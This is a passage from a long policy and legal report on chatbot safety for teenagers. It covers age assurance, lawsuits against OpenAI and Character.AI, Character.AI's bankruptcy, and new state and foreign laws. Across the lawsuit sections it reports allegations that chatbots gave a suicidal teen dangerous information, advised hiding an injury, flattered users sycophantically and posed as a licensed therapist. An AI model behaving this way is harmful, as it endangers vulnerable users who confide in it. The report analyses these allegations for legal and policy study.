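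The announcement gave no error rates, but hypothetical figures can illustrate the trade-off. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Suppose 100 million of them are minors, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would treat 10 million minors as adults and 45 million adults as minors. If OpenAI adjusted the system to misjudge only 1% of adults, it might recognise just 70% of minors. Nine million adults would then get the teenage version, but 30 million minors would get the adult one. Using the teenage version in cases of doubt means giving it to many more adults, which is the less dangerous error, so that fewer minors get the adult version.

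OpenAI's system may be far more reluctant to reclassify users than the company promised. Common Sense Media registered test accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may have behaved like adults in other ways, such as when they were online. But stated age is one of the signals that OpenAI lists, and a claim to be 13 surely creates some doubt about whether the user is an adult. The test did not measure how often the system recognises real teenagers, who might leave many more clues.

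Identity checks, such as a photograph of a passport or driving licence, are harder to fool, though a teenager can still borrow a parent's document or use an older sibling's account. The larger objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and attaching a legal name to these conversations would make a leak far more damaging. Some adults have no suitable document, and others would stop asking for help if they had to identify themselves. OpenAI accepts that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy, but considers it worthwhile in some cases or countries.

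A separate company can reduce this risk by checking the document and telling the chatbot's maker only that the user is over 18. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* asks policymakers to require age assurance that preserves privacy. Using a separate company would do so if that company deleted the document and could not see which service had requested the check. Facial age estimation requires no document, but many 17-year-olds look like 19-year-olds, so it works much better for recognising a child of 11 than for enforcing a limit of 18.

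These methods work better in combination. A company can accept a declared age under 18, use prediction to look for children among the declared adults, and ask for proof only from people whose declared age the prediction puts in doubt. Most adults would never have to show a document. In the example above, though, the company would still ask up to 45 million people for proof, so the accuracy of the prediction determines how many users have to give up some privacy.

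### Removing teenagers from companion chats

Some companies have decided to stop offering companion chats to teenagers. In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

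Unlike the other safeguards, excluding teenagers from companion chatbots does not depend on a chatbot detecting a veiled remark about suicide or on a parent reading an alert. It also fits the evidence, since companion chatbots did much worse than general assistants in the tests by Brewster and colleagues. Teenagers lose less without a role-play character than without a general assistant, which can also help with schoolwork.

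Ending teenagers' access to a companion chatbot can still hurt those who were most attached. A lonely 15-year-old who loses a character after a year of daily conversations may grieve much as some Replika users did. A company can reduce the shock by giving notice, shortening the permitted time gradually and offering human support to the heaviest users.

A ban also relies on the age check. It removes teenagers who gave their real age, but those who registered as adults remain, and the company may then treat them as adults in every other way. Some of the removed teenagers may move to a smaller app with weaker safeguards. Companies could find out how many do by surveying the users they removed. Without such a survey, a fall in the number of teenagers on one service is weak evidence that they are safer.

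A ban on companion characters would not have protected every teenager in the lawsuits either. It might have kept Sewell Setzer away from the character he talked to, if the service had known he was 14. But Raine and Mathias Habib both used ChatGPT, which the ban would not cover.

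## How courts apply negligence and product liability to chatbots

A family that sues a chatbot maker in the United States usually argues both negligence and product liability. Product liability can make a company responsible for injuries from a defective product, in some forms without proof of carelessness. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot maker liable for a user's suicide, so lawyers on both sides rely on one early ruling from Florida and on older cases about barges, churches, songs and machinery. State law governs most of these claims, so courts may reach different results in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued, and California, where Adam Raine's parents sued.

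### Whether a maker owes its users a duty

People who create a risk must generally take reasonable care not to hurt anyone who could foreseeably be affected. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, and Florida's courts ask whether the defendant created a "foreseeable zone of risk". A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people seems to fall under either rule. It is enough that the company could expect some of its users to be distressed children, even if it couldn't foresee a particular child.

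The companies' best reply is that the law distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A stranger who walks past a drowning man normally has no legal duty to rescue him. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The court limited that kind of duty to those with a closer responsibility, such as a hospital treating a patient. OpenAI could argue that its duty to chatbot users is no greater than a pastor's duty to the people he counsels.

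That would help the company against the complaint that it should have alerted somebody, but much less against the allegations that ChatGPT gave Raine dangerous information and advised him to hide an injury, because those allegations concern what the product did.

OpenAI has also disputed foreseeability in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is weaker when a user has told the chatbot outright that he wants to die. Even then, a court may have to decide whether a company knows about a message that only its software has processed.

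### What a reasonable company would spend

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. The employee who should have been aboard had been ashore since the previous day. When the case reached a federal appeals court as *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

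B < P × L

The loss in a chatbot case may be a person's life. American government departments put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million in 2024 prices, based on what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Courts do not use this figure to set compensation, but it is a plausible value for L in the formula.

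Suppose, using invented costs, that a company could run a $5 million programme of long test conversations with simulated teenagers. The programme would delay a new model by four weeks, costing the company $20 million in profit and its users $15 million in benefits, including the prevention of any suicides the new model would have averted in that time. The table shows how many deaths the programme must be expected to prevent to justify its cost.

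| Costs included | Burden | Deaths it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $5 million | 0.36 |
| Testing and lost profit | $25 million | 1.8 |
| Testing, lost profit and users' lost benefits | $40 million | 2.9 |

Suppose a large service's new model would contribute to ten deaths in a year, and the programme would lead to fixes that prevented five. P × L would be $68.5 million, and skipping the programme would be careless even counting all the costs of delay. A service with a hundredth of the users and the same failure rate would prevent 0.05 deaths, so P × L would be about $700,000. It could reasonably skip a $5 million programme, but not a $50,000 one that found the same faults. Clark's test of ten chatbots took at most 15 hours of conversation, so a small company can find at least some faults for much less than $50,000.

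Delay accounts for most of the burden in this example and is the easiest part to exaggerate. Some of the lost profit would go to competitors, which is no loss to society, and a company may be able to test while it finishes other work. But testing prevents harm only if the company acts on the results, and a safeguard that makes the chatbot less helpful also adds to B.

P is the probability a reasonable company would have estimated before the release, without knowing who would later die. A company can't make P zero by declining to investigate, because courts also consider what it should have known. Nobody has good figures for how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, so lawyers would argue over P far more than over the cost of testing. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instructions, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

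What other developers did is useful evidence of reasonable care, but a maker can't settle the question by showing that none of its competitors ran such tests. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

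### Causation when the death is a suicide

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They have made several exceptions:

- The defendant had custody or professional care of the person, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does.
- The defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental illness or an impulse that the person could not control.
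- The defendant meant to cause serious distress, and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A California appeals court accepted this in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

None of these fits a chatbot perfectly. A company does not have custody of its users, but the comparison with professional care is more plausible when a character claims to be a licensed therapist, as Garcia alleges one did. The exception for illness may apply to Mathias Habib, whose family say he was healthy before his conversations with ChatGPT. It is harder to apply to Raine, whose suicidal thoughts began years earlier.

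The families can also argue that suicide cannot break the causal link between a company's conduct and the death when the risk of suicide is what made the conduct careless. If a company should have tested its chatbot because suicidal teenagers might use it, a teenager's suicide is foreseeable. This is probably their best argument, though courts differ on how far to accept it.

In California, plaintiffs must still show that the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death, as Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend mainly on causation and on the facts of each case. A defendant is normally responsible for the harm it does to an unusually vulnerable person, so Raine's history would not excuse OpenAI, but it is still the company's best argument on causation.

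A claim about poor testing depends on an especially long chain of causes. Better tests would probably have to have revealed the fault, the company would probably have to have fixed it, and the fix would probably have to have saved this teenager. If each step is 75% likely given the ones before, all three together are only 42% likely (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), but in a civil case the family has to show that its account is more likely than not.

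That rule can be severe. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a medical negligence case that Ayanian cites, the California appeals court refused to let a family recover for a death that would probably have happened anyway, even if better care would have given the patient some chance of survival. Suppose 100 similar teenagers die, and a proper alert would have saved 40 of them. If the cases can't be told apart, each family can prove only a 40% chance that an alert would have saved their child, and the company pays nothing for 40 preventable deaths. Chat logs can reveal differences between the cases, which is why the exchange about Raine's plan to alert someone at home matters so much.

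### Defects in design and failures to warn

In a design defect claim, the court examines the product rather than the care the company took. A company could test a chatbot thoroughly, miss a dangerous flaw and still be liable. California uses two tests, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use, or if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

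Raine's parents rely on consumer expectations, among other arguments. Nobody expects a homework assistant to help a child plan his death, but it is less clear how safely an ordinary person expects a chatbot to respond to a veiled remark after 300 messages, when even psychiatrists disagree about good replies. Comparing a design's dangers with its benefits may suit such cases better. This test resembles Hand's formula, but the company must justify the design, so gaps in its testing could hurt its defence.

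A maker can be liable for failing to warn of a product's dangers even if those dangers were unavoidable. Under California's strict liability rules, the maker must warn of dangers that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. To prove negligence, the family must also show that a reasonable company would have given the warning. OpenAI said publicly in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. Raine's parents could argue that an earlier warning would have led them to check what their son was writing. A notice on his own screen might have achieved nothing, so the claim depends largely on whether and how the company should have warned parents.

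Strict liability applies to products, but courts have usually treated software as a service. Ayanian's example is a 1984 California tax case about programs supplied on punch cards, which is weak authority for a dispute about injuries. OpenAI still has a serious argument that ChatGPT is a service. Winning that argument would not end the lawsuits, because a service provider can also be negligent.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

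The most important ruling so far came in Garcia's case (6:24-cv-01903). In an order filed on 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) granted part of the defendants' request to dismiss the suit and denied the rest. Judge Anne Conway was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a legal claim.

Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google had to face claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Judge Conway dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because none of the alleged conduct was outrageous enough. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also left the case. Garcia had said at the April hearing that she wanted to drop the company, so its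 departure does not show whether a parent company can be liable.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for only some of the claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she separated complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from complaints about the app's design. Product liability covered defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The design complaints included the app's failure to confirm users' ages and give them more control over excluding indecent material, according to Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*.

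Courts have long hesitated to treat ideas as defective products. A court may treat a cookbook's binding as a product, but it is unlikely to apply strict liability to the book's bad advice. In Setzer's case the harm came through words, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those harmful conversations possible, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. A missing age check is an example of a design defect that does not depend on what a character says.

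Sycophancy is much harder to classify. Developers produce it through training choices, which seems like design, but users encounter it only as words. A court could treat a family's complaint about sycophancy as an objection to a training method that OpenAI could have changed without banning any particular idea, or equally as an objection to what ChatGPT said. The California cases depend heavily on this distinction because they blame sycophancy and human-like language, and Conway's order does not clearly settle it.

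Conway's ruling on Google relied partly on the company's 2021 decision not to launch the model. Google employees had allegedly warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. She found that this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not consider evidence of any later steps Google took to correct the problem. That is a fair criticism of the inference, but at that stage a judge must accept the complaint's facts and cannot weigh such evidence. Google would have been able to present it later.

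### Whether free speech protects a chatbot's replies

Character Technologies had relied mainly on the First Amendment. *When Chatbots Talk*, midwesterncitizen's essay about the ruling, says the company compared its characters' replies to music, games and online forums. Courts have dismissed similar lawsuits before. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

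Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive such speech. She left open whether the outputs are protected, while Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, says they are not, because they lack the human intention needed for expression. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory.

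The companies reasonably argue that people use chatbots to explore ideas, and that fear of lawsuits could lead companies to restrict the replies too much. But a record is the same for every listener, while a chatbot answers one person, who may just have said that he is suicidal. Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, some of them may not be protected. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) that the state could not ban people from encouraging or advising suicide, but could ban them from assisting it, even with words alone. Under a similar approach, allegations about dangerous information would be easier to pursue than those about bleak philosophy, which would weaken the case of Habib's family.

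### Misuse, terms of use and Section 230

OpenAI says that Raine broke its terms of use. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the real cause of the injury. A teenager who ignores a rule about parental permission, or says that a dangerous question is for a story, is behaving very predictably. The terms also may not bind Raine, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

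A jury could still find Raine partly responsible and reduce the damages. It would have to compare his conduct with what can be expected of a child of his age and experience, not with an adult's. For OpenAI, arguing in front of his parents that he was partly responsible would be painful and perhaps unwise.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to this protection because its own system composes the replies. The law does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the content.

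Character.AI could make a better argument than OpenAI, since users write many of its characters' descriptions. But a user who describes a character as a jealous boyfriend does not write what that character says to a 14-year-old. Courts have also limited the protection in cases about social media design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused blanket immunity because a company could fix some alleged defects "without altering the publishing of third-party content". Age checks and alerts to parents fit that description well.

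### The California cases against OpenAI

In November 2025, lawyers asked a California court to coordinate eight lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The petition alleged that OpenAI had sold ChatGPT without reasonable testing or safeguards and had not warned people of the risks. Five of the eight cases concerned deaths and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

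Four of the suits also alleged negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can itself establish a lack of reasonable care. They cited a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" is a problem for these claims, because a company can be careless about what its chatbot writes without intending it.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on 3 February. The 12 cases involved by then became *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and decide common legal questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI supported coordination, but Raine's parents opposed it. They had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs and probably feared losing that lead. The order paused all the cases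 until a coordination judge took over.

*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen suits had been filed and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED said the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Why the Raines now allege intentional misconduct

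Raine's parents originally accused OpenAI of reckless indifference, but in October 2025 they changed the accusation to intentional misconduct. They said they had learned that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide twice in the year before their son died, and they argued it had done so deliberately to keep people using ChatGPT.

The change could help them win larger punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of people's safety can be enough, so recklessness might already have qualified, but a jury would probably award more for a deliberate decision to put usage before safety. Proof that OpenAI meant to cause serious distress would also bring the case within *Tate v. Canonica*, which makes it easier to hold a defendant responsible for a suicide.

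Intent also affects how a court divides the blame. In 2020 California's Supreme Court held that intentional wrongdoers cannot use other people's negligence to reduce what they owe for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a son's companionship. OpenAI says that people around Raine ignored his requests for help, but blaming them would help the company much less if his parents prove an intentional wrong.

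But the Raines now have more to prove, because a company can change a rule on purpose without meaning to hurt anyone, and OpenAI's written rules always banned encouraging self-harm. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway dismissed the claim of intentional harm but allowed the negligence claim to proceed. The Raines' evidence of rushed testing and hundreds of flagged messages fits negligence or recklessness much better than a wish to cause distress. They risk less if they keep negligence and recklessness as alternative claims.

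### Settlement, bankruptcy and deterrence

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms, according to Fortune (2026). Conway then dismissed Garcia's case. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that these were individual suits, so other injured users get no share of the settlement.

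A settlement spares a grieving family years of litigation and the risk of losing, but it leaves other people with less information. Engadget's *Character.AI and Google settle with families in teen suicide and self-harm lawsuits* notes that without a trial, important details may never become public. Internal test results would have been especially useful to other families and developers. Doe (2025), the parent of another Character.AI user, told the Senate that the company was fighting to keep that family's lawsuit out of public view. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and judges in other states can ignore it.

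Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The lawsuits probably contributed to its failure, but it was losing so much money that it might have failed without them.

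A little-known investment company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million to license some of the technology and acquire some of the company's legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the new owner will keep the service running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

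Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims against the company would then normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer. The two cash bids total $44.7 million, less than the reported debt, so unless the company has substantial other assets, an injured user who has not yet settled may receive only a small part of any award. The buyer could also loosen the restrictions on teenagers, a danger that state attorneys general raised in a court notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

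Lawsuits deter carelessness only if a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a product contributes to ten deaths, a loss of $137 million at the official value of $13.7 million per death. If three families sue and settle for $5 million each, the company pays $15 million plus legal costs. A $40 million precaution that would have prevented all ten deaths would be well worth it to society but lose the company money. Insolvency weakens the incentive further, because a company with $20 million cannot pay more than that, however many people it injures.

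*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts how Character.AI's founders and dozens of employees left for Google in 2024, weeks before Garcia sued, as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Character.AI, which has since declared bankruptcy, had to deal with most of the consequences. Conway's decision to keep Google and the founders in the case was valuable to the families because bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, and Google can afford to pay.

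The lawsuits have already changed what companies do. After the families sued, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for teenagers and OpenAI announced parental controls, although neither had lost a trial. Bad publicity and the prospect of a large verdict can matter to a company that expects to survive, but they matter less to a small company that is running out of money and has few assets for a family to claim. Requiring such companies to carry liability insurance would help, because an insurer that might have to pay for a death would have good reason to ask for test results before setting a premium.

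## What statutes and regulators require of chatbot companies

Legislatures can set requirements for chatbot companies before anyone is harmed, whereas families can sue only afterwards. New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by the middle of 2026, although it names only eleven. New York and California have each since passed a second, stricter law. California's is SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

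The table compares the four laws. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer.

| | New York, 2025 | California SB 243, 2025 | New York, 2026 | California SB 1119, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly July 2027 |
| Honesty about being a machine | Reminder every three hours | Notice if users could be misled | No posing as a person to minors | Repeated notices to minors |
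| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis protocol | Crisis protocol | Ban on encouraging it | Crisis protocol with parent alert or direct helpline link |
| Other limits for minors | None | Few | Twelve banned kinds of feature | Time limits, memory off by default, restricted replies |
| Age check | None | None | Required | Required, unless all users get the protections |
| Testing before release | None | None | None | Risk assessment, with audits from 2029 |
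| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and families for some violations |

These laws do not all cover the same products. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT very probably qualifies. But most states exempt software, including virtual assistants, whose main purpose is not companionship. Some of their laws may therefore protect a teenager on Character.AI but not one who, like Raine or Mathias Habib, confides in ChatGPT.

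### Notices and crisis protocols

Every state in MultiState's comparison requires chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The usual interval is three hours, though Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that a chatbot character claimed to be a real therapist. A reminder might help a child who believes such a claim, but it would have done little for Raine, who knew that he was using ChatGPT.

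The same states all require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's 2025 law requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service (WSHU, 2025). OpenAI says ChatGPT often referred Raine to such help, so this duty would probably not have changed much in his case. SB 243 goes slightly further by requiring that the protocol aim to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide content. The company must publish the protocol but does not have to show that it works.

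SB 1119 adds a duty to act when a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported a stricter requirement, that companies would have to alert parents.

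A stricter rule requires a company that knows from a child's conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed or died to notify a parent, if practicable, and to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This rule might have led to a warning to Raine's parents about his earlier attempts, if a company counts as knowing what only its software has read.

### Limits for minors

SB 243 gives minors a few extra protections, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break and a ban on sexual images. These apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor, and the law does not define what counts as knowing. SB 1119 deletes these rules, apparently from 1 January 2027, since new California laws usually take effect on 1 January. The replacement rules start that July, so for six months California may have fewer rules protecting minors than it has now.

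From July, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. By his parents' account, Raine was using ChatGPT for nearly twice the daily limit by March 2025. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations will also be off by default. Memory can be turned on for users aged 16 and over if the company has effective controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures, such as limits on long conversations.

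SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or discouraging them from confiding in an appropriate adult. These rules address much of what the Setzer and Raine families allege. Oregon's new law also restricts simulated romance and emotional dependence, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

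New York's 2026 law is stricter in form. It bans chatbot behaviour including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Fox Rothschild, a law firm, contrasts this outright ban with the "reasonable measures" that other states require. California's approach resembles negligence law, because a company sued over an occasional bad reply could defend itself by showing that it had trained and tested its chatbot carefully. In New York the same reply could break the law however careful the company had been, although the attorney general is unlikely to sue over a single flattering reply.

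California requires companies either to use an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or to protect every user as if they were a child. New York instead requires several methods of age assurance, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### Testing and audits

Most of these laws require companies to display notices and maintain protocols, but not to show that a chatbot is safe before releasing it. MultiState's comparison lists no testing requirement among the laws' main provisions. The New York State Senate's new law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, has sections on the ban, enforcement, age and scope, but none on testing. An earlier draft of SB 243 required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis,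 but the final law does not.

SB 1119 partly fills the gap. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that they can use. It must summarise its test results for each type of harm the law covers, describe its methods and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. An update that materially changes a chatbot's performance also needs an assessment, so OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update would probably have required one.

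The law sets no minimum score, though, and does not require testing with long conversations or simulated teenagers. The company does not have to show anyone the assessment before release. It can even benefit from testing badly, because it has to reduce only the risks the assessment identifies. A company that relied on single-turn tests, like the one on which GPT-4o scored 100%, might find almost nothing to fix.

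Independent auditors could expose poor testing. Companies must have their existing companion chatbots audited by January 2029 and every two years after that. From then on, a new companion chatbot will need an audit before its first release, and so will any update that the company assesses as riskier for children. The auditors will check whether the company has complied with the law and describe how it tested its safeguards, but the public will see only a summary.

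Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Character Technologies would almost certainly have qualified for this exemption. A company that excludes children can avoid both the assessment and the audits, but it must still check users' ages.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits. Like similar laws in California and New York, SB 315 mainly covers catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Under a definition like that, separate suicides would not count, however many there were. An auditor could approve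 a developer's precautions against catastrophe without examining how its chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers.

### Reports, penalties and the right to sue

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made and what protocols they use. An earlier draft of the bill would also have made them count how often a chatbot brought up suicide. The number of referrals alone is hard to interpret, because it rises both when more users are in distress and when a company gets better at detecting distress, and it leaves out dangerous replies.

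Injured users can sue under SB 243 for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 1119 lets families sue over violations of its rules on crisis protocols, default settings, notices and restricted replies, but not over a missing or careless risk assessment. Only public prosecutors can directly enforce the duty to assess risks. SB 1119 does not replace existing law, so a family suing for negligence could still cite a missing assessment as evidence of carelessness.

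Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court decided that a negligent failure to carry out an assessment had affected only one child, the maximum penalty would be $5,000, much less than the cost of testing. If it had affected all of a chatbot's 200,000 young users in California, the maximum would be $1 billion. How strongly the penalties encourage testing may therefore depend on how courts define an "affected" child.

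Earlier, tougher drafts of SB 1119 would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, and would have allowed families to claim punitive damages (drafting history published by CalMatters, 2026). The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would have helped families most, because they could have relied on it when a chatbot caused harm in a way that no specific rule covered.

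New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a January draft, would have let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and the user then self-harmed, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. That would have moved the burden of proving causation, often the hardest part of a family's case, to the company. Accounts of the signed law, including Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), describe enforcement by the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 in civil penalties.

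### Bills in Congress

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. It would also create criminal penalties for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage minors to kill themselves. A rival bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would set federal standards for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

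In August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved a different package, which would require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents manage their children's use of chatbots. The House had passed its own child-safety package in June. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that senators want technology companies to have a duty to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, and that the House version lacks one. Such a duty would write the basic idea of negligence into federal law.

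None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states against regulating it.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. They do not have to prove carelessness, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including software used over the internet. OpenAI argues in California that ChatGPT is a service outside product liability law, but it will find that argument hard to make in Europe under the directive.

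A European court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive does not require testing before release, but a company with poor test records may struggle to rebut these presumptions.

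Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, comes closer to requiring tests in advance. Companies whose services children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, and must do so again before significantly changing a service's design. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content. It covers a site where users publish chatbot characters for other people, but may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot that does not search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

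Australia has industry codes specifically for companion chatbots, which took effect in March 2026. They require services to keep children away from sexual conversations and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies that break the codes can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The country's online safety regulator had already ordered four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protected children.

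### Enforcement by federal and state authorities

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Snap. Their answers could be very useful to families and researchers, but the commission used a power meant for studies, not prosecutions, and a similar study of social media companies took almost four years to produce a report.

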